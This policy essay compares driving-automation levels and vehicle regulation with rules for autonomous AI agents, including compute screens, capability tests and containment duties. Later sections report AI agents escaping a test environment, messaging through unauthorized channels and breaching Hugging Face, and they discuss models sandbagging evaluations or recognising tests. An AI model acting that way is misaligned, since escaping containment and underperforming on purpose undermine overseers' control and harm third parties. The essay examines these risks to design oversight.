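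A level also describes a feature, not a whole vehicle. The same car might have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that levels apply to features because a feature may not always be on, or even available.

### A level is a claim about design

The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it intends the user and the system to share the work. SAE International states that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify the level. Someone who watched a car drive 100 miles by itself couldn't tell whether it was at Level 2 or Level 4, because the difference is whether a person was supposed to be supervising. An industry consortium similarly concluded in *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* that an outsider needs the manufacturer's description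 of a feature's proper use to classify it correctly.

Poor performance doesn't automatically change the level. A Level 5 feature stays at Level 5 even if there is one road it can't handle. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the person who must take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, so a company can't lower the level just by putting an employee in the driver's seat.

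An automation level is therefore much closer to granted autonomy than to autonomous capability, and resembles the user roles that Feng and colleagues propose for AI agents. A time horizon, by contrast, is measured by a test and doesn't depend on what the developer intended.

J3016 avoids the word "autonomous". Some people use it only for Level 5, others use it for every level, and some state laws apply it from about Level 3. The equivalent international document, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, is due for revision.

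### What the law attaches to a level

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses the levels to decide who must report crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers Level 2 systems and "automated driving systems" (Levels 3 to 5). According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, companies must report a crash if the technology was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. A company must therefore report such a crash even if its system handed control back just before impact. Some less serious crashes must also be reported, but only if the car had an automated driving system.

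NHTSA found that companies reporting under earlier versions of the order had sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. The scheme's long-term future is uncertain. Mondaq gave April 2026 as the order's expiry date and described a plan to replace it with a permanent rule. In a 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, NHTSA asks for approval to collect the reports for another three years.

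California requires permits for Levels 3 to 5 but not for Level 2 features. A manufacturer needs separate permits to test with a driver, to test without one, and to deploy its vehicles to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also withdraw permission. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law has let police send the manufacturer a notice when a car driving itself breaks a traffic rule.

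Germany's Road Traffic Act draws similar distinctions without using SAE's numbers. Since 2017, it has let drivers turn their attention away from traffic while a qualifying feature is on, provided they stay ready to take over when the car alerts them or when the need is obvious. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets the Act's definition. Since 2021, the Act has also allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch such a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but needn't watch it constantly.

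The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces levels with a "self-driving test". A vehicle passes if its manufacturer designed a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Unlike J3016, the test depends on both what the manufacturer intended and what the vehicle can do.

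Even after a pass, the government must authorise the vehicle and specify where and when the feature may drive. Some features require a "user-in-charge", who must be able to take over. While the feature is driving, this person is immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from how the vehicle drives, and a company answers to the regulator for the vehicle's behaviour instead. Journeys without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

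The newest rules are two texts that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted in June 2026. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that both texts separate features by whether they need a fallback user. The first is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country decides how to adopt. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that it doesn't automatically change US law. The second, Regulation 185, lets participating countries recognise one another's approvals.

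The United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect sooner, in about a month. The rules don't cover driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so the boundary between Level 2 and the levels above it will remain important.

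### One feature, two descriptions

Tesla told the California DMV in 2020 that its driver assistance was Level 2, which meant it needed no autonomous vehicle permit. The company sold the same technology to the public as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability".

By November 2023, the DMV had brought accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences (Fox Business, *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*). Tesla argued that the department had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016. An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in 2025 and sided with the DMV. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

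The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, as it announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. Electrek reported a deadline of 60 days, while Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reported 90. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and described Full Self-Driving as "supervised". In February 2026, the DMV decided that these changes were enough to avoid the suspension.

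The case was about advertising and did not change the Level 2 classification. This is consistent with J3016, under which a feature can properly be Level 2 because its instructions tell the driver to supervise, even if its name suggests that she doesn't need to. Tesla could therefore comply by changing its wording, without changing how the car drives or applying for a permit.

The label also did not put all the responsibility on drivers. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had looked away to find his phone. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, which said it would appeal.

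If a law lets companies classify their own products, regulators should therefore consider more than the form a company files. Advertising can cast doubt on a classification as well as on a test report, so a regulator could reclassify an agent that its developer registered as a supervised assistant but sells as a worker that finishes the job overnight. The UK Act addresses part of this problem by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Regulators should also act quickly. By Tesla's account, the DMV knew about the name "Autopilot" at least 11 years before its decision.

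### Where the comparison breaks down

Driving is a much better subject for levels than the work of a general-purpose agent.

| | Automated vehicle | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Driving on a road | Whatever the user asks and the tools allow |
| Operating conditions | Stated roads, speeds, weather and area | Can change with every new tool, website or permission |
| Fallback | A particular person, or a safe stop | Often nobody in particular, and stopping may leave a job half done |
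| Safety record | Crashes and miles | No agreed list of incidents or unit of use |

J3016 can base its levels on who performs "the entire" driving task because that task has only a few parts. An AI agent might research a market, write a program and email a customer in one session, with a person closely involved in one part and absent from the others. A single level for the session would hide these differences in involvement.

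The fallback is even harder to reproduce. A driving licence is some evidence that a person can take over a car, but nobody checks whether an agent's user could finish its work. The agent might also take thousands of steps overnight before the user returns. Stopping isn't always safe either. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's payroll to a new system could leave some employees paid twice and others not at all.

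Vehicles also have a natural unit of use, the mile, which makes it possible to calculate how much driving would show that a fleet's death rate is below average. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, its true death rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, so it would need about 250 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million) to show that its rate is below the national average. NHTSA's crash reports are not enough on their own, because the calculation also requires the number of miles the cars drove.

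Which of two AI agents looks safer can depend on whether incidents are counted per task or per hour of work. Suppose one agent completes a million one-minute tasks and causes ten incidents, while another completes 10,000 five-hour tasks and causes two. The first has 10 incidents per million tasks and the second has 200, so the first looks 20 times safer. But per 1,000 hours of work, the first has 0.6 incidents and the second has 0.04, so the second looks 15 times safer.

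Even with these advantages, the UN negotiators didn't set a numerical performance threshold. Their rules require automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer has to support that claim with a "safety case", a structured argument backed by simulations, track tests and road trials. According to the official who presented the drafts, they rely more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in use than on pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*). This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as proof that an agent is safe or dangerous, but a weaker reason not to use one to decide which agents need a safety case.

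### What AI law could borrow

Some parts of vehicle law would work for agents despite these differences. One is classifying features separately. An agent might have one mode that drafts emails and another that sends them and pays bills. The operator's duties could depend on the mode in use, as a driver's role depends on which feature is on. Logs would have to record the mode so that people could tell after an incident which duties applied.

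A second lesson is to tie each claim to its operating conditions. J3016 calls the combination of a level and an operational design domain a "usage specification". An agent's equivalent could list its permitted jobs, tools, accounts, spending limit and maximum time between human checks. The limits should also hold in practice. Manufacturers design Level 3 and 4 features to monitor their own limits and prevent operation outside them. Likewise, software described as only for bookkeeping shouldn't be able to open a trading account.

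Liability should move with control, as it does under the UK Act. If a company tells customers that they needn't watch its agent, the company should be liable for what the agent does within the stated conditions. If the agent prompts the user for help, responsibility should pass to her only after she has had a realistic chance to understand the problem. A provider that relies on its own staff to step in when the agent fails should have to disclose this. Under J3016, a feature that occasionally depends on a remote person for fallback is Level 3, not Level 4, even if the passenger never notices.

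Finally, someone other than the manufacturer has to check the claims. Outsiders found Volkswagen's emissions software by testing cars on the road. The UN rules also don't rely on a single laboratory result. According to Sidley, the draft includes internal and independent external audits, and authorities may demand demonstrations or more tests. Vehicles must also carry a tamper-resistant recorder that stores safety data in a standard format. An agent's developer could keep comparable logs of its actions, handovers and approvals.

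## How would a regime work that screens by compute and decides by capability tests?

A company that builds a driverless car knows which rules will apply before the first road test, because it decides whether the car will need a driver. An AI developer can't choose its model's time horizon in the same way, so someone has to measure it. A law triggered only by measured autonomy gives nobody a reason to take that measurement.

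Suppose a statute requires developers to test any model with a time horizon above eight hours and report the result. This rule is circular, because nobody knows whether a model must be tested until somebody tests it. A developer that never tests may be breaking the law, but a prosecutor could prove it only by running the skipped test. A legislature can avoid this problem by requiring every developer to test, or by basing the duty to test on a fact the developer already knows, such as training compute.

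Heim and Koessler propose the second option, a compute filter, though they think most requirements in a complete body of AI law shouldn't depend on compute. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) also describes a compute threshold followed by extensive risk assessments for developers above it.

### From the budget to the retest

The process would start when a developer budgets for a training run. If the planned compute exceeds the screening threshold, say 10^26 operations, the developer would notify the regulator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists four things a government could require: notice before a large training run, information about physical security and cybersecurity, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. A government could collect all of these except the test results before the model exists.

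*Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and proposes that an agency decide before training whether a project is significant enough for a certification board to oversee. The applicant would state how many operations it planned to use and estimate the model's abilities at several checkpoints during training. Time horizons depend heavily on later training and on the scaffold, so these estimates can justify preparing for a powerful agent but can't prove that one will result.

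*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that current compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. The 2023 US order offered a partial check by also requiring reports from cloud companies with clusters above 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The government would have known who was renting out enough chips for a training run of that size, even if no developer had reported one.

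The screen should be public even if the test is secret. The executive order of June 2026 has a secret test and no public screen. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, a classified benchmark of cyber abilities determines which models are "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency controls the designation. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government finished the accompanying framework in August but did not disclose the document or its metrics.

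Developers can accept classified tests while participation is voluntary, but under a binding version they couldn't find out whether the law applied to them. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests adding a public screen based on compute or capability and keeping the detailed tests classified. Under export controls, the government already publishes performance limits for computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods secret.

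After notifying the regulator, a developer must have the model tested on an approved suite, with a minimum standard of elicitation. A public body then compares the result with the autonomy threshold, which is the only step at which measured autonomy affects the developer's duties. The developer takes on further duties if the model is above the threshold; otherwise, the model returns to the ordinary rules until something changes.

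Sometimes the change doesn't come from the model's developer. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason in steps. It immediately improved every sufficiently capable model, so earlier predictions about all of them were out of date. After a discovery like that, the regulator should be able to order retests of a whole group of models.

### What the screen saves

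This example uses invented figures to show what a screen contributes. Suppose developers produce 200 models in a year and 20 are truly above the autonomy threshold. The test flags 90 percent of the models above the threshold (its sensitivity) and clears 85 percent of those below it (its specificity).

If the regulator tests all 200 models, it finds 18 of the 20 that should be flagged (20 × 0.9) but wrongly flags 27 of the other 180 (180 × 0.15), so most of the 45 flags are wrong. Now suppose a compute screen first selects 60 models for testing, including 19 of the 20. The test finds 17 of those 19 and wrongly flags 6 of the other 41. The regulator misses three of the 20, one because of the screen and two because of the test.

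| | Tests | Correctly found | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 200 | 18 | 27 | 2 |
| Screen passes 60 models, 19 truly above | 60 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| Looser screen passes 100, all 20 truly above | 100 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Outdated screen passes 60, 12 truly above | 60 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

Compared with testing all 200 models, screening by compute first misses about one more dangerous model but avoids 140 tests and 21 false alarms. At two weeks per evaluation, one team would need nearly eight years to test all 200 models and a little over two years to test the 60 left after screening.

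Raman and colleagues recommend building a margin of safety into thresholds. In this example, loosening the screen to pass 100 models catches about one additional dangerous model, but it requires 40 more tests and produces six more false alarms. That could be worthwhile if the additional model could do serious harm.

The last row is more worrying. If distillation and better algorithms let eight of the 20 models fall below the screen, the regulator would miss all eight even with a perfect test, because they would never be tested. It would see the number of flagged models fall from 23 to 18 and might conclude that AI was getting safer. To find out what had happened, it would have to test some models from below the screen every year.

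A fixed compute threshold can also send too many models to testing. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A threshold at that level would eventually send as many models to testing as this example has in total. Raising it would require fewer tests but miss more of the efficient models, so the regulator would need other ways to find them.

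### A capability score for the EU

In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published two studies by outside experts that propose ways to run the testing stage. In one, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) combine several benchmark results into one score and compare it with a reference model's score.

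They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that a benchmark with widely spread results doesn't dominate. They then apply principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. They interpret this combination as general capability. In their example, which covers 33 models and four benchmarks, it accounts for 69 percent of the variation and gives this formula:

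Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, and G is its result on GPQA Diamond, whose questions can take an expert more than half an hour. M is its result on MATH level 5, a mathematics test, and H is its result on HumanEval, a test of simple programming. All four are fractions between 0 and 1. GPT-4o got 73.5, 43.9, 47.6 and 90.2 percent on the four benchmarks, which gives a score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The study uses GPT-4o as its reference model, so the threshold is 0.99, which nine of the 33 models reach. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o only as an illustration and would leave the choice to the regulator. By July 2025 they considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic.

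The ranking is fairly stable. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the benchmark results changed the order of only about nine of the 528 possible pairs of models. But errors of that size can still change whether a model crosses the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond would have put it over. The simulated errors were often larger than that.

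A badly run test can cause a much bigger mistake. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of the 33 models because it kept running out of its word allowance before answering, while the same company's DeepSeek-V3 came fifth. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept and list this failure. A developer that wanted a low score could cause the same failure on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if the regulator gets a substantially better result with the developer's stated method, the regulator's result should count.

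To save money, the study proposes testing models in stages. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take GPQA Diamond and MATH, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent, and only then the remaining benchmarks. In the study's data, the first stage would have eliminated 19 of the 33 models, none of which scored as high as GPT-4o overall. This method screens models by capability, but someone would still have to require every developer to take the first test.

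The worked formula doesn't measure autonomy, since a model can do well on all four benchmarks without carrying out a long task. Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose two agent benchmarks, a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified and a short version of MLE-bench, which covers machine learning engineering. They left both out of the worked example.

Adding the two agent benchmarks would help less than it seems, because the score is close to a plain average. Suppose model A gets 80 percent on each of the four original benchmarks and 20 percent on each agent benchmark, while model B gets 50 and 70 percent. With equal weights, A averages 60 percent and B about 57, so a threshold of 58 would cover the weaker agent and exempt the stronger one. Under the staged approach, B would never take the agent tests, because its 50 percent on MMLU-Pro would end its evaluation at the first stage.

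The criteria for choosing benchmarks also favour short tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark may be too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one person more than three days. METR's evaluations take at least a week or two. METR also keeps most of its tasks private, whereas Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that developers can test themselves. They ask for only a basic scaffold, because they want to compare models rather than find the most each can do. An autonomy determination would need a separate test with its own threshold.

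A companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), has a similar gap. It measures attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. An agent needs all four for long tasks, but none of them shows whether it can finish one.

### Adding a safety trigger

The other October study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), argues that capability scores alone would miss models that are unremarkable in general but unusually willing or able to help with something dangerous. It proposes a dual trigger that combines general capability with results from safety benchmarks, which test for specific harms.

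Every general-purpose model would take a cheap set of capability tests, along with quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored low and showed no warning signs would usually need no more testing. More capable models would then take detailed safety tests, as would any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnostics or critical infrastructure. Giving the cheap tests to every general-purpose model avoids the circularity. In the EU, training compute would still help determine which models are tested, because the Commission uses 10^23 operations as a rough guide to which models are general-purpose.

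Vanschoren's proposal comes closer to measuring autonomy, because he lists METR's time horizon among the emerging benchmarks for loss of control. But he describes safety benchmarks as revealing a model's propensity for harm, while a time horizon measures capability. The time horizon could therefore fit in either half of the dual trigger, and a drafter would have to choose which half to put it in.

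The proposal also doesn't settle whether a model must fail both kinds of test or only one. Suppose the capability and safety tests are two ways to find the same dangerous models, each with the 90 percent sensitivity and 85 percent specificity from the earlier example, and their errors are independent. Flagging only models that fail both tests would find 81 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag about 2 percent of the others, while flagging models that fail either test would find 99 percent and wrongly flag about 28 percent.

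A high score on autonomy capability tests should be enough by itself to trigger duties such as reporting and security, because someone who steals a well-behaved model can retrain it to behave badly. Safety test results are more useful for deciding how widely a developer may deploy the model, though a reassuring result is weak evidence if the model recognized the test.

### Which duties for which evidence

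The invented example also shows how the evidence gets stronger at each step. Before any screening, a model has a 10 percent chance of being above the threshold (20 ÷ 200). The table lists the chance after each step and the duties that might suit it.

| What the regulator knows | Chance of being above the threshold | Suitable duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model is below the compute screen | Under 1 percent | Report incidents |
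| Model is above the screen but untested | 32 percent | Notify, contain, secure the weights, test |
| One positive test | 74 percent | Report the result, strengthen security, require human approval for risky actions |
| Two independent positive tests | 94 percent | Limit who may use the model and for what |
| Evidence of imminent, severe harm | Can't be read from the score | Suspend development or use |

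The regime requires basic security before the test because nobody can recall a stolen model. A 32 percent chance is high enough to justify the expense of that security if a theft would do great damage. Limits on deployment are costly for the developer and can usually wait a few weeks for a second test if the model isn't yet on sale.

Human approval is a useful middle step because it is easy to reverse. After one positive test, the regime could require the developer to ship its agent with approval switched on for payments, deletions and changes to access rights. Operators would have to make sure that someone read each request before approving it. If the second test came out negative, an update could remove the approval requirement.

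The second test raises the chance to 94 percent only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Running the same harness again would repeat any fault in it, and a model that sandbagged once would probably do it again. A different team should therefore run the second test, with different tasks and its own scaffold.

Suspension needs a different kind of evidence, that harm is imminent, which a 94 percent chance that a model can complete eight hours of work doesn't provide. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that treats suspension this way, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework behind the bill covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. These developers would have to test their models, and registered outside evaluators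 would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a listed kind to the Department of Commerce.

Only the department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Going to court protects developers from hasty decisions by officials, but a hearing could be too slow if an agent has already escaped. An emergency order lasting a few days would cover the time until a judge could hear the case. As of November 2026, no proposal in Congress for a power to suspend dangerous systems had become law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

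### When the test itself does harm

The duty to contain a model has to start before the test, because agents can escape during it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, agents escaped from their test environment, communicated through unauthorized channels and broke into Hugging Face (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

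This was more likely because OpenAI, to find out what the models could do, ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. It later found that their tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. Testing with those safeguards on would have been safer, but it would have shown less about what someone who stole the model could do with it. A law that requires strong elicitation therefore also has to make developers contain the models securely during testing.

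Some protections don't make a test less accurate. Testers can isolate the computers from the internet, use software to monitor the agents' reasoning, and give a particular person the authority to stop the test. OpenAI had monitors that could read the models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

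A containment duty can't depend on the test result, or it would be as circular as the eight-hour rule. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. Applying that rule requires judging a new model's ability before testing it. A statute could avoid this problem by presuming that every model above the compute screen is also above the autonomy threshold until a test shows otherwise.

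Containment also has to cover training. The first unauthorized message from one agent to others appeared on 12 May, during a training run, 60 days before agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Some staff noticed this activity in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

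OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This changes the default from continuing to stopping. A law could require the same default without specifying any technology, and could require companies to record each decision to continue.

The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The developer should therefore run the full autonomy test before giving an agent real permissions inside the company, and use cheaper tests during training to show when the model is getting close.

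After that, the developer could repeat the test every three months while training continues. California already requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use by default, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If a company's best model improved at the rate METR has measured since 2024, its time horizon would roughly double between tests. The developer of a model that scored more than half the threshold should therefore have to meet the stricter duties immediately or run the next test sooner.

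### Ways in from below the screen

In the example, the 60-model screen misses one dangerous model, which is among the 140 that nobody has to test. If the regulator tested 14 of those at random, it would have a 9 percent chance of finding the dangerous one (0.1 × 0.9) and would wrongly flag about two others. If it instead tested ten models identified through tips and incident reports, and the dangerous one was among them, the chance of finding it would be 90 percent, with one or two false alarms.

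Published benchmark results could serve as one such pointer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A law could require an autonomy test for anything that meets this definition, whatever its training compute. That would catch a distilled model whose developer advertises nearly frontier-level results. It would also catch a system that owes its performance to a start-up's scaffold, since the definition covers systems as well as models. A developer could avoid the test by not publishing results, but it would then have little evidence of performance to show customers.

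A developer should also have to test an agent that copies itself to an outside server or breaks into a company's network, even if the model took only 10^24 operations to train. An incident shouldn't trigger all the duties immediately, because it may be weak evidence of capability, as with the shop agent that issued a refund. This approach works only if developers must report incidents involving models below the compute screen, which the state laws don't require.

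Whistleblower rules have the same limitation. California's law forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires those developers to set up internal reporting channels. An engineer at a small laboratory whose model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have to rely on other laws. Her warning might be the only way for the regulator to learn about the model, because the company doesn't have to file anything. The protection should cover anyone who develops or tests general-purpose AI.

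The regulator also needs the power to order a test, on suspicion, of a model below the compute threshold. Under the EU's rules, the Commission can designate such a model, but it then has to justify applying the full systemic-risk duties. Ordering a test would require less evidence, perhaps a credible tip or an unexplained jump in benchmark results, and the test would supply the evidence for any further action. A small developer may be unable to afford a two-week evaluation, so the regulator should pay for any test it orders on suspicion, at least if the model turns out to be below the capability threshold.
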